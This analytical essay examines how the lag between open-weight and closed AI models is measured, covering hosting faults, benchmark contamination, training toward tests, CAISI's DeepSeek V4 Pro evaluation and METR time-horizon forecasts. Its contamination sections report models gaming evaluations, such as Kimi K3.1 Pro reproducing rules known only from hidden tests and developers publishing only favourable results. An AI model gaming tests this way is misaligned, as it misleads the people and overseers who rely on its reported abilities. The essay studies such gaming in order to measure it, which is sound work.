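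Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services across four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per test. The outputs of eleven differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a false-alarm rate of about 1% per service, chance alone would explain fewer than one of these. The true number may be higher, because the test counted a service as different only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit versions. Perplexity accounted for four of the eleven and Amazon Bedrock for three. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, but the paper states that the work had no connection with the company.

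Different outputs are not necessarily worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. But some distances were large, and the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

Newer methods use the reference model more. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that takes a single answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. It then works out where the service's answer ranks in the local model's probabilities. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, so a cluster at one end is evidence of a change. This suits a tester who pays the service for every answer but can run the local model cheaply.

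Another approach is to give the hosted and local copies the same random seed, which should make them produce nearly the same text. Epoch AI notes that such checks need a correct local copy, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings such as the seed, which not every host offers.

Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model. The best substitute is a set of answers saved earlier from the same service, as Gao and colleagues suggest. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the serving software or a hidden instruction. If the service was faulty when the answers were saved, the comparison would register its repair as a change. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that none of the monitoring studies it reviews, including Chen and colleagues', states the smallest change it could have detected. When such a study finds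 no change, readers can't tell how large a change it might have missed.

### Pinned snapshots and a fixed reference

The easiest precaution is to request a dated snapshot and record the date and settings of each run. The snapshot protects against silent updates, and the date lets readers check the run against incident reports, which often appear only after the test is over. Anthropic published its full explanation of the 2025 bugs six weeks after the first one began. Spreading a test over several days also makes it less likely that a temporary problem determines the score.

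An open-weight model can serve as a fixed reference for detecting changes in the rest of the test set-up. AISI describes such models as "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". A tester who keeps one set of weights on their own machines can run it again with every new batch of models. If the reference model's score falls from 62% in March to 58% in September, and the drop is larger than chance would explain, then the harness, the grader or the tester's own software has changed. The tester can find the cause before blaming a new model or crediting it with progress.

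As with a revised index, adding 4 points to every score from September would not be a safe correction. By testing both a weak and a strong reference model, the tester could at least see whether the effect depends on a model's ability. Neither reference can reveal a fault on a closed developer's servers, so the tester would still need to save some of the closed model's answers and compare them with new ones from the same snapshot.

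## Contamination and training toward the test

A model may do well on a test because it was trained on the questions or very similar ones. Checking the snapshot, the host and the harness won't reveal this. If open-weight models are trained this way more often than closed ones, their measured lag will be too short. The main reason to suspect that they are is that they score closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones.

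### How a leak changes a score

The clearest case is verbatim leakage, in which a test's questions, often with their answers, end up in the training data. This can happen by accident, because people copy public benchmarks onto many websites and developers train on much of the web. Near-copies, such as translations or the same problem with different numbers, can have a similar effect and are harder to remove because a search for matching text misses them.

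A developer can write practice tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and includes tuning a model to a test's answer format. Such practice can teach a real skill, so the score misleads mainly when people take it as evidence of wider ability. A developer can also improve its published results without any training, by testing several versions of a model and reporting the best, or by leaving out benchmarks where the model does badly.

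For leaked questions, the effect on the score is

measured accuracy = (1 − c)a + cm,

where c is the share of questions that leaked, a is the model's true accuracy and m is its accuracy on the leaked questions. If a fifth of a test leaked, and a model with a true accuracy of 60% gets 95% of the leaked questions right, it scores 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. The leak has added 7 points.

The gain equals c(m − a), so weaker models gain more. With the same leak, a model with a true accuracy of 75% would score 79%, and the gap between the two models would shrink from 15 points to 12. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily change the lag in months. If every closed model had trained on the same fifth of the test, the frontier's measured rate of progress would also shrink by a fifth, and dividing the gap by that rate would give the same lag.

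Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones compare a new open model with an older closed one. A public test has usually been on the web longer by the time developers train the newer model, so the open model can gain more from leakage even if its developer filters the data as carefully as everyone else. Suppose leakage adds 7 points to the open model's score and the older closed models had seen none of the test. If closed models improve by 2 points a month on that test, the leakage would shorten the measured lag by three and a half months.

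### Detecting leaked questions

One check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In 2024 Zhang, Da and colleagues did this with GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic problems modelled on the public school-mathematics test GSM8K. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop.

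Researchers can also give a model the beginning of a question and see whether it can write the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had improved when trained with random rewards. When given the first 60% of each problem in the public test MATH-500, it completed more than half of the problems word for word. It could not do this with problems published after its release. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards may therefore mainly have helped the model recall answers it had already seen.

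Qin and colleagues check for leaked test questions without showing the model any part of them. They gave a different question from the same test to four open-weight base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) and let them keep writing after the answer. Some continued with other questions from the test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, in order and with the official solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the text, any options and the answer all matched.

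The table shows what share of two tests had leaked, and each model's average score on 20 benchmarks before and after Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
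| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last with the adjusted score, but that score assumes the model would have failed every leaked question, which is surely too harsh. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, which implies that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and about 86% of the others. If its accuracy on the others is its true accuracy, leakage added about 5 points rather than 74. The real effect could be larger, because the method may have missed some leaked questions and counted them among the others.

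For the same reason, a clean result is only weak evidence against contamination. None of the four models recited a complete MATH-500 problem, but the problems could still have been in their training data.

All four of these models are open-weight, and researchers have far fewer ways to examine closed ones. Developers rarely release a closed model's base version or describe its training data. Statistical methods look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that this signal can be weak in modern models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only published scores and compares benchmarks to see whether scores on one of them rose after its release.

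Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, audited two closed and four open models, all released by 2025. Reddy judged 13.8% of a sample of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to be contaminated, and estimated that this added 3.0 to 5.4 points to scores, depending on the subject. The worked example had a larger effect, 7 points, because more of the test had leaked.

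### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The best-documented leak in closed models concerns SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and leaked solutions.

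Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). For example, one test requires a function name, get_annotation, that does not appear in the task description. If all 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%.

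GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. Some of the solutions may have been good guesses. In at least one case, though, the model wrote in its reasoning that a parameter required by the hidden tests was probably added in a later version of the software.

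OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three closed models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini did so from a task's identifier alone. This shows that leakage affects closed models too, but OpenAI did not publish a rate for each model or test any open-weight ones, so we can't tell from the audit whether open or closed models benefit more. A leaderboard that Willison reproduced lists the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 at 75.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 75.6%. Given the flaws and leaks, that near-tie is poor evidence that the two models are equally good programmers.

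OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete fixes could account for most of these passes, since human reviewers found such tests in 9.4% of all tasks. Memorization could explain some of the rest, though OpenAI had found less leakage in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

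### Practice on lookalike tasks

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model on which Raschka's three-month lag is based, shows some of the clearest signs of training toward a particular test. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Ten days later, Schaeffer and Räuker published an examination of its behaviour on Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks from a command line and hidden tests check the results.

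Qin and colleagues report that 23.3% of K3.1 Pro's attempts contained rules found only in those hidden tests, compared with none of the attempts by its predecessor, K3. When Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro still followed the old rule.

Qin and colleagues repeated part of this work. K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for K3. When they prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. An automatic judge counted the cases, and some rules are easy to guess. In one task, K3.1 Pro correctly listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test allowed in a four-part chorale, but any harmony textbook gives standard ranges. K3's six cases roughly indicate how often guessing succeeds, and K3.1 Pro had more than five times as many.

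It is harder to say how much this raised K3.1 Pro's scores. The benchmark MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. In Qin and colleagues' tests, K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the altered versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The scores may have fallen because the altered tasks are harder. Qin's team ran no closed models on them, so these results can't show that open models' scores drop more than closed models' do.

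Closed models can also score much lower on new tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares scores on two versions of the company's programming benchmark. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3% and Grok 4.7 from 47.6% to 28.6%, but Claude Opus 5.5 only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The new version has larger tasks and stricter grading, so most models should score lower. The unequal drops could mean that some developers had trained toward tasks like those in the older version, or that the harder tasks revealed differences the easier ones had hidden.

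LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 referred to being evaluated far more often than Claude and GPT models did. Heavy training on benchmark-like tasks could produce that habit, but the habit doesn't show that K3's scores are too high.

### Choosing which results to publish

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how some companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best measured score would be about two standard deviations of measurement error above their true level. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the top version's lead would be genuine, provided the company released that same version.

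On this leaderboard, the advantage went mainly to closed models. The study found that the site showed them to voters more often than open models, which gave their developers more data to tune on. This would make the lag of open models look longer, while people usually suspect that contamination makes it look shorter.

Developers of open models also choose which results to publish. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's announcement and beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Those scores may all be accurate, but the counts depend on which benchmarks Moonshot selected, and adding ten tests of hacking ability would probably have changed them.

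### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

The spring 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks makes the most direct comparison between public and private tests. The lag was 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones, measured by when models crossed fixed scores. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

They inferred that developers of open models had failed to filter out all the test questions, had trained toward the tests, or both. They also speculated that the lag on real work is even longer, because developers train on benchmark-like tasks in general and the leading closed laboratories have more data from paying customers.

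The two groups differ in more than secrecy. All three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning tests are private, so they could not separate the effect of secrecy from that of the subject. The people running the tests differed too. Epoch AI ran three of the public benchmarks itself, with the same software for every model. Scores on most of the others came at least partly from developers or outside contributors, and about 70% of the GSM8K figures came from developers' own reports. Several private benchmarks had one independent evaluator for all models. If developers of open models reported scores from unusually favourable settings, the public lag would look shorter even without any leakage. (Poor hosting of open models on private tests would add to the difference.)

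Some of the private tests were also less private for developers of closed models. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI, evaluators have to send the questions through its developer's API, whereas they can run an open model themselves without its developer seeing the questions. This doesn't show that any company trained on the questions, but if one did, its models would have reached each score too early, and the measured lag before the first open model matched that score would be too long. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each supply two of the eight private benchmarks, so this bias could affect half of them.

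### CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation allows a closer look because CAISI ran both the public and the held-out tests. The table lists its nine benchmarks, starting with the largest gaps between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The weights follow from CAISI's rule that its five subjects count equally, as do the benchmarks within each subject.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Weight |
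|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% | 20% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% | 10% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% | 6.7% |
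| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% | 6.7% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |

V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are nearly level in mathematics. The top three benchmarks carry half the weight and account for about 18 of the 20 points in the weighted average gap. CAISI calculated the lag from a latent-ability model fitted to individual tasks, not from that average. The model gave V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260.

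By CAISI's rule, 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three. A difference of 460 points therefore multiplies them by

3^(460 ÷ 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5.

If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, which makes its odds 12.5 times as high. The gap may look much smaller in the scores on any one test. On PortBench, for instance, V4 Pro scores 44% and GPT-5.5 scores 78%, an odds ratio of only 4.5. Both ratios can be right because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro had odds of 10:1 on half the tasks and 1:10 on the rest, for a score of 50%. Multiplying all the odds by 12.5 would raise the score only to 77%, since the easy half had little room to improve.

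The two-month estimate came from tests DeepSeek chose, on which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI's results partly support this. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and trailed it by a point on GPQA Diamond. Anyone who used only those five tests would conclude that V4 Pro had caught up with Opus 4.6. The difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates therefore comes mostly from which abilities each side tested, and DeepSeek need not have misreported any scores.

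DeepSeek's own estimate of 3–6 months is also closer to CAISI's figure than the gap its scores suggest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire notes that the company's report likens V4's reasoning and agent skills to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. McGuire considers this broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

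Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three unusual tests produced most of CAISI's gap. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the full score with its statistical model. Outsiders cannot examine PortBench. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert prefer the ECI's range of 3–7 months since DeepSeek-R1, though they think both CAISI and Epoch use harnesses too simple to show what the models can do.

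The objection about the estimated score is strong, because cybersecurity carries a fifth of the weight and has no other benchmark to balance it. The objection about harnesses seems weaker. GPT-5.5 reached 78% on PortBench with the same simple agent, so that agent didn't prevent good results, though it could still have suited OpenAI's model better than DeepSeek's. Lambert and Brand disagree about the true gap, which Lambert believes is larger.

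### Whether leakage explains the difference

PortBench and SWE-bench Verified offer the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, because both concern software and CAISI used the same kind of agent for both. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is held out. That is what we would expect if V4 Pro had seen more of the public test. But PortBench tasks involve rewriting a whole tool in another language rather than fixing a bug, and CAISI allowed twice as many tokens for them. Also, if a sixth of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are unfair, GPT-5.5's score of 81% is already close to the ceiling, which leaves it little room to extend its lead on that test.

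The largest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI took those challenges from a public website and does not list the benchmark as held out. So public availability alone is not enough for open models to match closed ones.

An earlier evaluation found much the same pattern without PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, which supports the view that the type of task matters. In late 2025, CAISI compared the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5 using only established benchmarks. Kimi trailed by 3.1 points on GPQA and 0.5 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and led by 1.3 on SMT 2025. It trailed by 15.1 and 33.5 points on two cybersecurity tests that require a model to work as an agent.

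The clearest public example is ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks concern real weaknesses in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Those models achieved the most serious kind of exploit on an average of 20 tasks, while K3 achieved it on none. This result would be a puzzling exception if leakage had made K3 look equal to the frontier on public tests in general.

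Open models may also generalise less well, even with clean data. Clark (2026) suggests this in *Import AI 465* after noting that AISI found a longer lag on extended attacks than on narrow security tasks. Models whose developers concentrate on mathematics and short questions would score well on those tasks and worse on unfamiliar work. Leakage would produce a similar pattern, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

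Closed models also vary in ability. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes a test of finding errors in research papers, in which GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known errors and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, found 51.5%. But Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found between 51.9% and 54.1%, so most of the 26-point gap reflects one unusually good model. The results are similar on the hardest tasks in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, where the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 3.8%, far below Claude Opus 4.8's 13.4% but close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.7%.

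Hosting faults are less likely to explain CAISI's result than to explain the gap between public and private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. As with GLM-5.2, that check makes a large fault unlikely but could miss errors in tool calls.

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce and has a national interest in the comparison. It also keeps PortBench private, so DeepSeek cannot check the tasks or the grading. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones where V4 Pro did well. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which one would not expect from an agency looking only for faults.

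Leakage and training on similar tasks probably explain some of the difference between scores on public and private tests. There is direct evidence of both in some open-weight models. But nobody has shown that they raise open models' scores more than closed models', and the differences in subject matter between the tests seem large enough to explain much of the gap CAISI reported.

### What a decisive test would need

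To isolate leakage, researchers would need public and secret questions that differ in nothing else. They could have the same people write one large set, assign each question at random to a public or a secret half, publish the public half and wait for developers to train new models. They would then test open and closed models on both halves and calculate

extra inflation in open models = (open public − open secret) − (closed public − closed secret).

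If open models scored 75% on the public half and 65% on the secret half, and closed models scored 80% and 76%, the extra inflation for open models would be 10 − 4 = 6 points. With one open and one closed model, each half would need about 1,650 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. That number would be lower if the same questions were hard for both models, and averaging over several models would also help a little.

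The testers would have to run the open weights themselves and give every model the same harness and budget, or show that each had a harness that suited it. They would also have to keep the questions secret, which is difficult because testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers. One solution is to test all the models at the same time, use the questions only once and then publish them so that others can check the grading.

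Parts of this design already exist. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam because open benchmarks favour transparency and closed ones favour secrecy. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests twenty models on questions kept off the public web until publication, and compares models with different training cut-off dates to look for remaining leakage. Neither includes a matched public half.

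Even a matched pair would not detect practice on similar tasks, because that practice would help equally on both halves. To measure its effect, testers would need another set that requires the same skill in an unfamiliar form, which MaxxBench tries to provide. They would also have to show that the unfamiliar tasks are not inherently harder, perhaps by giving both versions to people who had seen neither.

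## Forecasts that use the lag

If open-weight models lag closed models by four months, the gap in ability is larger when closed models are improving quickly. To estimate that gap, forecasters have to combine the lag with a rate of progress, and an error in either one carries over into the forecast.

### From months to task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses capability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task, usually in software, would take a human expert, and fits a curve to each model's results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If the best open model is now where closed models were some months ago, and closed models' horizons have doubled at a steady rate since then,

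ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

Mozilla combined a 4.4-month lag between open and closed models with a 5.5-month doubling time for task length. The lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model should manage tasks 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as long as the best open one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest doubling time, about 3.6 months. With that doubling time, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3, and the eight-month lag CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives 4.7. The table also includes METR's (2026) doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

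| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 4.4 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

A faulty baseline changes this ratio by changing the lag. In the earlier invented example, leaked questions cut the measured lag from six months to four. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the shorter lag would lower the ratio from 3.2 to 2.2.

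The doubling time seems to be the more certain of the two inputs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the ratio for a 4.4-month lag between about 2.2 and 2.6. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would affect open and closed models alike, so it would mostly cancel out of the ratio. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

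Most of the table is only illustrative, because it combines lags and doubling times from different sources. Mozilla found its 4.4-month lag in data where closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months. If that doubling time is now 3.6 months and closed models still manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, the lag should have fallen to 2.9 months. Keeping it at 4.4 months assumes the gap in ability has grown. CAISI's eight-month lag isn't based on task lengths.

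The ratio is also easy to misread. Mozilla puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve. But a model with a 12-hour horizon should fail half the 12-hour tasks and still complete some longer ones. The 12-hour estimate is also rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

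Equal ratios of human time do not always represent equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A group of models still passing through the 2-to-30-minute range will seem to double its horizon quickly.

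### The open models in METR's data

METR has tested few open-weight models. It evaluated six DeepSeek and Qwen models in mid-2025, and its update log also lists gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The total is eight, or nine if the six did not include DeepSeek-R1, which METR had tested in March 2025. The log runs to 8 May 2026 but lists no new open-weight models after November 2025. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

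The few available results suggest a longer lag than Mozilla's. METR found that DeepSeek models from mid-2025 were similar to frontier models from late 2024, a lag of at least half a year. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gives Kimi K2 Thinking a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than eight months earlier. These models are too old for their results to contradict a figure for September 2026. METR also tested Kimi within two weeks of its release, when hosting faults are most common.

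Mozilla cites version 1.1 of METR's data and calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". But louismegatron, who did a similar analysis, notes that version 1.1 contains no Chinese models, which excludes every open model in the log except gpt-oss-120b. Calculating a doubling time requires more than one model, so Mozilla's 3.9-month doubling time for open models must be based at least partly on other data, perhaps from Epoch AI, which Mozilla also lists as a source.

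That 3.9 months matters for forecasts because it is shorter than the 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

If closed models instead doubled their horizons every 3.6 months, the ratio would slowly grow and open models would never catch up. A forecaster could thus predict parity by the following summer or no parity at all, depending on the doubling time they used for closed models.

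louismegatron argues that the gap matters less than it seems, because a Chinese model can match an American one by trying each task twice and still cost less. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two attempts at p = 0.5 give 75%. This only works if p is estimated separately for each task. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved those remaining tasks half the time, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. Someone would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

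### Lines fitted to the lag

Some forecasters extrapolate the lag. In June 2026 Dborin examined a chart circulating on Twitter that showed the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking since summer 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin offered the date half in jest, then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them had stayed just under five months throughout.

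The two results are compatible because coding had changed far more than the other subjects. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks had grown moderately.

On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of about three months. This is not an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index, and Artificial Analysis had by then also replaced the version of the Intelligence Index that Dborin used. Still, the flat average, which assumed no change, was off by a little under two months, while the straight-line trend was off by about three.

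The underlying problem is that few releases determine the trend line. A chart can show a lag for every month, but between releases the lag just grows by one month each month, so two years of monthly points may contain only a handful of independent measurements. Suppose five open models appear six months apart, with lags of 9, 7, 8, 5 and 6 months. A straight line fitted to these lags reaches zero about 40 months after the last release. If the last model's lag is 4 months instead of 6, the line reaches zero after 21 months, and if it is 8 months, after 99.

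Errors of two months in a single lag are common. Epoch AI's average for 2026 changes by that much depending on how it treats near-ties. The choice of curve also matters, since a lag that halves in each era, as SemiAnalysis proposes, would never reach zero. The spring analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, during much of the period when Dborin's line was falling.

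### Algorithmic progress and its reference point

Forecasts of AI progress often include an estimate of how quickly training methods improve. Researchers usually express this as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the computing power an old method needs to reach some result divided by the computing power a new method needs to reach the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

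Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for that gain with experiments on small models. They removed improvements from a Transformer one at a time, and most were worth less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs (an older kind of network), multiplied to a predicted total of 21.7 times. The measured total was lower, at 7.9 times, probably because some improvements overlap. Even with generous published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test, the total came to about 76 times.

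They attribute most of the missing efficiency to scale. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as their Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to the amount of computing typically used to train a notable model in 2023, the switch to early Transformers alone would reduce the computing needed by a factor of 352, and all changes together would reduce it by a factor of about 3,360. That is a long extrapolation from Transformers with at most 29 million parameters, but Whitfill's correction, which may lower the older estimate by about a factor of ten, would lead to a similar figure.

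If a method's advantage grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, trained with more computing power each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two. A forecaster who took the 63% as the rate at which today's methods are improving would count the weakness of LSTMs at large scale as new progress.

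The LSTM could also be an undertuned baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every type of network, but they acknowledge that a more extensive search at each scale might improve the LSTM's results. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on how to scale LSTMs.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also leave out data. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes mostly from data. Gundlach and colleagues allow a factor of up to three for better data, and now cite that work as a reason to think newer datasets could matter more. Counting better data as algorithmic progress would raise the measured rate without any change in the models.

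Multiplying the speedups claimed in individual papers would give a much worse estimate. Suppose ten papers each claim a speedup of 1.4 times, but each method would be only 1.1 times faster than a well-tuned baseline. This is roughly what happened with several new optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters. The claims multiply to a speedup of 29 times, and the true gains to 2.6 times. Overlap between the methods would reduce the true total further, and some of the gains might disappear in larger models.

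METR's tests avoid this error because they measure finished models. If a developer adopts an optimizer that is said to double training speed but raises it by only 10%, the model's score reflects only the 10% gain. Tests of finished models have other problems, such as leaked questions and unsuitable harnesses. When METR revised its test suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had to estimate the rest.

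### What forecasters got wrong

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that they generally underestimated AI progress, despite exaggerated claims about new methods. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts.

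| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
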